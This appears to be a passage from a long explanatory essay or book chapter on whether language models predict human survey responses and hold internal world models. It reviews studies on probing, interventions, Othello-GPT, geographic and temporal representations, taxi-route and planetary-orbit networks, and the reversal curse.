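Models can also predict people's answers without any record of their past behavior. Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write one personality questionnaire from a manual of psychiatric diagnosis and another from books on astrology. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GPT-4 predicted the average answers, and which answers would go together, before 600 adults filled in the questionnaires. Its predictions were close to the results for both. The traits that astrology groups under one element, such as fire, did not go together in real people, so GPT-4 cannot have made its predictions just by repeating the astrology books. Monsa suggests that language models absorb the structure of human psychology as a by-product of learning language.

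Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder, because it means predicting how answers will change. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and their colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 the messages and questions from each experiment, described imaginary respondents, and asked how these people would answer. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the predicted and real effects were strongly correlated, but that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than using either alone.

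GPT-4 is less reliable at reproducing how people respond when one influence depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They reproduced 76 percent of the main effects, such as a message working on average, but only 47 percent of the interactions, such as a message working better on young people than on old people.

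Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 of them. The predictions were 78 percent accurate overall, but less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models may have read the results in training.

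In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) reduced this problem by using only results released after the models' training data ended. The models received the researchers' plans and forecast the size of each effect without web access. The studies covered many kinds of intervention, including school phone bans. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, an error of 0.05 is 5 points.

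On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. Newer models mostly did better than older ones, and the exaggeration that Ashokkumar and colleagues found had nearly disappeared. Some of the models' accuracy may come from the plans themselves, since researchers often include pilot results or the effect size they expect, and forecasts were better for longer plans. The models had also already been trained as assistants and reasoned at length before answering, so the scores do not isolate what they learned from pretraining.

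### Simulating a particular person

Forecasts for a group can be accurate even if forecasts for its members are poor, because individual errors partly cancel out. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave the interviews to language models, and had the models answer the General Social Survey as those people. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 percent of their answers, a simulation would match 68 percent of that person's answers.

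In this design, the interview provides facts about the person. Pretraining lets the model use those facts to predict answers to questions the interview never covered, such as how someone who talks a certain way about their job is likely to feel about taxes. More recent results are less encouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a new study in which such "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable and mainly studies ways to use their answers alongside those of real people.

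### Saying, doing, and who gets written about

People often write about their views on climate change but rarely record everyday actions such as leaving a light on. A model that learns from text should therefore be better at predicting opinions than actions, and Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found evidence of this. They used data from an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, answered in place of each participant. On a 100-point scale, the models' average error was 15 to 18 points for beliefs and support for policies, but over 40 points for environmental action.

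The people simulated by GPT-4o-mini acted on their beliefs much more than the real participants did. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in the simulations and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from the person's values and beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted opinions generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behavior changes less than attitudes improved its estimate for one message, barely changed it for another, and made it much worse for a third.

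These errors are hard to notice because the simulated answers look realistic. For individual answers, the three models were nearly as accurate as simple statistical models fitted to human data. But their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large, roughly 9 points against 4.

Some groups also write much more than others, or have more written about them. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* notes that forecasts of people's opinions are typically most accurate for Western, English-speaking and richer countries, and that models tend to portray other groups as more uniform than they are. Accuracy can vary within a country too. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions for the American experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Fine-tuning does not automatically correct the imbalance, since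 Centaur's training data also come mainly from rich Western countries and omit participants' ages and personalities.

Simulated respondents can also vary less than real ones, even when their average answer is right. One cause is how researchers collect the answers. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a policy, and a model's probabilities match this exactly. Drawing answers at random from those probabilities would give a split of about 60 to 40, but taking the most probable answer each time would make every simulated respondent a supporter. Post-training may reduce the variety further, because it rewards answers that suit a helpful assistant, and many people in a survey would answer differently.

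## Do trained networks contain models of the things their text describes?

The dispute over Centaur is hard to settle from its predictions alone, because it is seldom possible to tell from them how a network arrived at them. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They use probes to read facts from this activity. They also perform interventions, in which they change the activity, as Radford and colleagues did by fixing the value of a neuron in their review network, and check whether the output changes as it should.

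### Reading the activity and changing it

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the network's activity. Researchers set the w's and b by training the probe on examples whose answers they know, then test it on new examples. If the answer is a quantity such as a latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. An R² of 1 means every estimate is right, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can read more complicated codes but also compute more of the answer itself.

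A probe can succeed without revealing much about the network, for example by memorizing which words go with which answers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for memorization in which researchers give each word a random label. A probe that learns the random labels as easily as the real ones is probably memorizing. Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, where nothing the probe reads can come from the network's training.

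Even a probe that passes these controls provides only correlational evidence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the middle layers of networks that count objects in pictures, the activity for the objects affected the network's answer, although probes could barely read the count from it. In the last layers, probes read the count accurately from the activity for the objects, but that activity no longer affected the answer.

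Changing information inside a network provides stronger evidence than finding it there, because the change tests whether the network uses the information. But almost any damage to a network will change its output, so the test counts as evidence only if the new output is correct for the altered fact.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment to combine the two tests. The researchers trained a small network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change discs several squares away, and a disc may change color many times in a game.

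The network, Othello-GPT, was trained to predict the next move in 20 million lists of random legal moves. It never received a board or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the tokens showed which squares were neighbors.

Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To test for memorization, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening on the square C5, a quarter of the possible games. This copy's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

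The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares in the trained network and 26.2 percent in an untrained one, so the network's representation of the board came from training. Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent even in the trained network.

For the intervention, the researchers chose one disc and adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified the disc as the opposite color. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers also received information about the original board. The network then predicted the next move. If the edited board had eight legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong move and every missing one. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the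 network's predictions before the edit.

They also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 before the edit. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the network could not have memorized which moves follow positions that never occur.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by color, while Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Recovering the color requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a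 weighted sum. When the probe's categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", its accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as high as 99.6 percent.

This also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer to change a disc's owner, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler clues may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its late-game predictions correctly, so it probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

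Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. The result is therefore not specific to one network. It does depend on Othello being unusually simple, because a list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas a newspaper leaves out nearly everything about the city it describes.

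### Places and dates in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a map of the real world in the base models of Llama 2, which learned from text alone. Gurnee and Tegmark entered names such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra" into the models, recorded the activity at the last token, and trained linear probes to estimate coordinates or dates from that activity. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights.

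| Names | Number of names | What the probe estimated | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

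Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the network. If the network's activity showed only which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and put every French town in the middle of France. The probe would score well even though the network did not represent where France was.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own estimate was. Random guessing gives 0.5. The average error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the country and 0.164 when it did not. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this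 weak evidence that the network itself contains some geography.

A recent challenge is that much of this geography can be recovered without a network. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probing with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of 300 numbers that summarize which other words each word tends to occur with. Probes on the averaged vectors of the words in a name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly at finding the right country or century. Within a country, both methods ordered places poorly. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people with the same name, matched the smallest Llama 2 model on year of death.

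*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why word counts contain a map. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that word vectors learned from such counts arrange the months in a circle, and that similar regularities put years along a line. The arrangement survives even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months together, as one would expect if something else, such as the season, also influences which words appear with each month.

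The statistics of words and the layout of the world are compatible explanations. Text has a map-like structure partly because the world does, and a network trained on text can learn that structure. But Barenholtz's comparison shows that a successful probe is poor evidence that a network has learned more than these associations between words.

Some evidence suggests that Llama 2 uses the information the probes found. Gurnee and Tegmark identified a neuron in the smallest model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They tested only these three titles, and the neuron tracked dates rather than places.

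*How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* (2025), a blog post, tested models' knowledge of geography through their answers instead of their internal activity. The author gave assistants one pair of coordinates at a time, asked whether the location was land or water, and made a map from the probabilities of the two answers. At two degrees per pixel, a map of the globe takes 16,200 questions. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion weights, answered "land" everywhere. The map from the 7-billion-weight version showed separate blobs for Eurasia, the Americas and Oceania, and maps from larger versions showed a recognizable Africa and South America.

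The author argues that the smooth blobs indicate general knowledge, since memorized locations would produce spikes of land around cities. That seems partly right, but nearby coordinates are also similar numbers, so a model could produce smooth shapes from a rough idea of which ranges are land. The maps also reflect more than pretraining, since all the models had received post-training, and a Qwen model specialized for programming drew a much worse map than its general-purpose counterpart. Some of the models were also trained on images, but a text-only Llama model with 405 billion weights drew one of the sharper maps, so images do not seem to be necessary.

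### What a good predictor has to keep track of

These experiments looked inside a network for something a person would recognize as a map. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) instead started from the theory of prediction, which specifies what a network needs to store.

Suppose a machine prints a repeating pattern of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and then a 0 or a 1 chosen by a coin flip. Someone who starts watching partway through does not know which part of the pattern comes next. The second column gives the probabilities that the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the coin flip, in that order.

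| Symbols seen | What comes next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The probabilities in the second column are the observer's belief state. Each new symbol x changes the belief state η to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the chances of printing x while moving from each part of the pattern to each other part. The denominator adds up the new values, so that dividing by it gives probabilities that sum to one. Andreas's author types work in the same way, with the probabilities of A-, B- and O-type authors as the belief state.

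The best prediction for the next symbol is the same in all three rows, but the predictions for the symbol after it differ. A predictor that kept only the next-symbol probabilities would lose information it needs one step later. The theory therefore implies that the best predictor must distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for later symbols, even when the probabilities for the next symbol are the same. In Othello, the board determines the probabilities of all later moves, so the belief state is the board. This would explain why a network trained only on moves came to represent the board.

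Shai and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear probe recovered the same fractal from the network's activity. Another process produced two random bits, then a third that showed whether the first two differed. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but only weakly matched the differences between their next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore stored more information than it needed to predict the next token.

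That study used tiny networks and no interventions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes read the belief states from the models' activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, including in two text-only Llama models. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers replaced the belief state in the activity with the correct one, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated one, so the models were using this information.

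The models did not use all the information in their activity. Qwen3.5-9B had enough information to predict better than it did, but it typically predicted about as well as a simple statistical model that considers only the last three to five letters.

Models trained on ordinary prose are harder to test, because nobody can list the hidden states behind a novel. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that experiments on artificial sequences cannot show what happens with natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for groups of features arranged like belief states. Only one group had support from both predictions and interventions, a result the paper treats as preliminary.

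### How the prediction task shapes the map

The theory specifies what information a network needs but not how the network arranges it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied this arrangement in a world simple enough to calculate exactly. A walker started at the center of a grid and took 20 steps left, right, up or down, ending at a set point. The networks received up to eight of these moves and learned to predict the next one. In one version the walker had to return to its start, in another it could finish at either of two points, and a third added obstacles.

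Perfect prediction requires only the walker's position and the number of steps left. For example, a walker four squares due east of its endpoint with four steps left has to go west at every step.

The transformers learned an efficient way to compute this. Their first stage averaged all the moves so far, with roughly equal weight on each. After right, right, up and left, the average displacement is a quarter of a square to the right and a quarter of a square up. Combined with the number of steps, this gives the position. Averaging discards the order of the moves, but prediction doesn't depend on it.

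At this stage, the networks for different versions had almost the same map. The better-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 against one another, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement. Later processing reshaped the map to suit the next move in each version, and similarity dropped, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43. With obstacles, the walker had the same next-move probabilities on three squares, but the network still represented those squares differently, so it retained more about position than it needed to predict the next move.

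Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, predicted the moves equally well. Probes could also read the position from them, but it was mixed with other information and did not form a separate map. The prediction task therefore determines what a network has to learn. The network's design affects how easy that information is to find, so a network without a separate map has not necessarily learned less.

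### Structure that a model learns but cannot use

A model may also be able to use an internal map for one task but not for another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on an invisible grid or line. For the grids, each prompt contained a long random walk from word to neighboring word. As four open models read the walk, their internal activity for the words came to mirror the layout, and they could continue the walk correctly.

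The models struggled to name the next word in their reply when the walk was in the user's message, even though their activity mirrored the grid as well as before. In a harder task, the prompt added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, then asked for a new case. The models were right about 40 percent of the time on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

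Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert" for a task if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it to answer. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering. These did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both are now more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

This does not contradict the belief-state result. The models that Balcells and colleagues studied used what they had learned to continue the same sequence. Lepori's models could also do this, but had difficulty when they had to use the structure for a different task.

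Models may do better when a prompt describes a layout directly. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions on models given descriptions of where objects were, and concluded that the models encode linear maps of the described space.

### Maps or simulators?

Othello-GPT clearly has a world model in the weak sense, because researchers can read the board from its activity and change its moves by editing the board represented there. It also has part of what the strong sense requires, since it finds the correct position after move sequences it has never seen. On Andreas's scale, it resembles an orrery. A simulator would also have to handle changed rules, such as a version of Othello in which diagonal lines do not flip, and these experiments did not test that.

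The Llama 2 results support the weak sense for dates, though the intervention was small. For places, they show a map that a probe can read, but ordinary word associations explain much of it. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such maps are only ingredients of a model that could predict causes and effects. The land-and-water answers show that assistants know some geography, but they don't show how assistants store it.

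Balcells and colleagues have the best evidence that large language models track hidden states, though again only in the weak sense and for simple artificial processes. The grid-walking networks can compute how their position changes with each move, but only under the rules they were trained on. Lepori's experiments suggest that we should also ask which tasks a world model helps with. A grid that helps a model continue a walk but not follow a new rule is a world model only for the first task.

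Dubois cites Othello-GPT and Llama 2 to argue against LeCun, but LeCun's test is whether a network can simulate the world, and a map of where cities are doesn't show that it can. Experiments have found networks that predict taxi routes and planetary orbits well without a coherent model of either.

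## Where do the learned models fail?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and they may choose any column that is not full. A program that gives every column a probability of one seventh on every turn has no information about the board, but it picks a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are hardly ever full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them, so a good test has to compare long continuations as well as the next move.

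### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They used taxi records to build sequences that listed an origin, a destination and a series of turns, each in one of eight compass directions. They trained separate networks, none of which received a map, on shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

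The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their next turns were legal, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97 percent of the pairs of places that were not in its training data.

The researchers then ran two stricter tests. The first used pairs of different routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead. The taxi can make the same moves after either route, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1 percent after the other route. If any turn did not meet that threshold, the pair failed.

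In the second test, the routes lead to different corners or have different destinations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also treats as legal after only that route. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats as legal after only one route that really are legal after only that route. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

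| Training routes | Same corner | Different corners, precision | Different corners, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The same-corner test is so strict that a network that accepted 98 percent of the continuations would still fail about half the pairs if failures were independent. The scores also depend on the 1 percent threshold. At a threshold of one in 10,000, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on the same-corner test and still tells different corners apart almost perfectly. At one in a million, it scores 0.99 on the same-corner test, but its recall on the different-corner test falls to 0.11 because it accepts almost any continuation. The other two networks do poorly on the different-corner test at every threshold tried.

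To see what map the random-walk network's routes implied, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes and drew a map from them, adding a false street only where a route could not follow a real one. The map had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that passed over other streets. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

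This matters when the network is forced to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let it continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
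| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path training routes average just under 40 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes include at least one. About a third of routes also failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90 percent accuracy, when the taxi was there. They also edited the activity to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct final turn from the new position, which it never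 did without the edit.

The network had trouble keeping track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and on a long route that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position becomes weak. Another intersection's pattern can take over, and the network then picks a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Positions on long routes that were still far from the destination made up 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the positions in the map test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the same-corner score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

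This reply does not work for the networks trained on shortest paths. In the smaller of the two, only 12.7 percent of intersections passed the 90 percent mark. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the right intersection in 91 percent of examples, but a high average can hide many places that a network represents poorly. Both networks also represented the direction of the destination, which helps explain how they found good routes despite their inaccurate maps.

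The training routes made more difference than the training method. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on the shortest paths to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and added terms to the loss to keep their internal activity consistent. The same-corner score rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. Size alone doesn't explain the gap either, since the network trained on paths with traffic had as many weights as the random-walk network and scored 0.05.

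### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

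A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 in solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers then measured the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when a few examples are compatible with many. Their "inductive-bias probe" trains copies of the network on many small invented tasks, rather than reading its internal activity as the name suggests. The answer to each task depends only on the true state of the world, which for planets consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relies on this state should give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, even on examples outside the small training set. The orbit network did not reliably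 do either.

A more direct test used Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples the program found five different formulas. One was

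F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When a simple method received the true states instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the tokens. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the tokens showed which ones stood for nearby positions. The network had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its representations of the tokens with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, it is difficult to calculate a force that depends on distance.

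Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two recent positions are enough to estimate the planet's velocity, and predicting its motion with Newton's law requires no earlier positions.

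The network with the longer history made better predictions because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Lower error was therefore associated with Kepler's description rather than Newton's, which counts against the expectation that better prediction leads to deeper laws. However, the setup was simpler than the original, and the probes show only that the force can be decoded from the activity, not that the network uses it.

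### Many local rules

A network that predicts well without a coherent model may learn a large collection of local rules, each of which works in some situations. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, even though it does represent the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the network seems to compute the state of the Othello board. For example, if a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule is often right but also fires when it shouldn't, and later layers then have to correct the result. The network's estimate of a square can change back and forth several times before it settles.

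The model seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal, and the researchers found individual neurons in three of the eight layers that together detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. These may help because some squares, such as the corners, are never playable in the first few moves.

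The researchers could not rule out that the network also learned a short general method. In the discussion below the report, several readers questioned whether the contrast between local rules and a general method makes sense. A conventional program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and a transformer has to do many of them at the same time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the result of up to 60 moves, and it cannot feed its finished board from one move into the calculation for the next. Many overlapping rules may be close to the best it can do. This seems right to me, so finding local rules is not enough to show that a network lacks a model. That depends on whether the rules work together in unfamiliar cases.

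In their 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A perfect predictor would distinguish such boards, but confusing them doesn't affect predictions of the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, so mistaking one for another often does no harm.

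A transformer trained on Othello moves did no better than an untrained one on the inductive-bias probe, whose tasks gave each board an arbitrary label. When the task was instead to judge which color had more discs, the trained network was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent, so what the trained network had learned from the moves helped it answer a new question about the board.

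Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, then had a program play against them using only legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The program got every network to break the rules. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67 percent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97 percent against the program. In most of the networks, the board state that a probe could read had no causal effect on the next move, unlike in Othello-GPT.

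By contrast, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. This is hard to explain with rules that only react to the current board. But Leela receives the board directly and learned to win games, so this finding does not show what a model learns from predicting lists of moves.

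### The reversal curse

A network can also fail to connect facts it has learned. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Tom's parent is Mary" may be unable to complete "Mary's child is". The problem affects facts learned in training, not facts given in the prompt. The failure makes sense because the loss on the first sentence rewards the model for predicting "Mary" after "Tom", but not for predicting "Tom" after "Mary".

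*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) treats this as one case of a general problem. Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that obey a rule. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 leads back to state 2. They trained networks on 95 percent of the possible steps and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the rule and the training steps.

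In ordinary training, the network sees every state along a path. Trained this way, it learned the training steps perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Using 17 times as many weights, larger worlds or longer training did not improve the results.

The researchers then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states. The network received "from 2, left, then right" instead of "from 2, left to 1, then right to 2", and had to work out where it ended up. Average accuracy on the missing steps rose to 96 percent for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and actions that equal two others in succession. Hiding the intermediate states forces a network to combine steps, rather than memorize each one separately. But no network learned a rule under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

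Accuracy also fell quickly when a missing step depended on other missing steps. With paths of two actions, it was 95 percent for conclusions that followed directly from the training data, 49 percent for those that needed one more round of inference, and 15 percent for those that needed two more. With paths of four actions, accuracy for conclusions that needed one more round rose to 95 percent.

Detkov and Thomson tried the same approach on pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights, fine-tuning them on family relations and similar facts about 512 people with invented names. Some models received sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others received "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for grandparents, the second group was right 73 percent of the time, while the first group did barely better than chance. The second kind of sentence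 nearly states the answer, but in an artificial world the method still worked half the time when the researchers removed such hints.

Neither wording taught the models to identify children from their parents, so the best-known form of the reversal curse remained. One reason is that a parent can have several children. In an artificial family tree where everyone had one child, hiding the intermediate states gave 99 percent accuracy. Adding a 10 percent chance of a second child lowered accuracy to 63 percent, and a 75 percent chance lowered it to 3 percent or less.

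### Does varied text help?

Most of these networks were small, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. A language model is trained on descriptions of streets from guidebooks, novels, accident reports and planning disputes, so rules that work for only one kind of text help it less with prediction. This may lead it to learn more general solutions.

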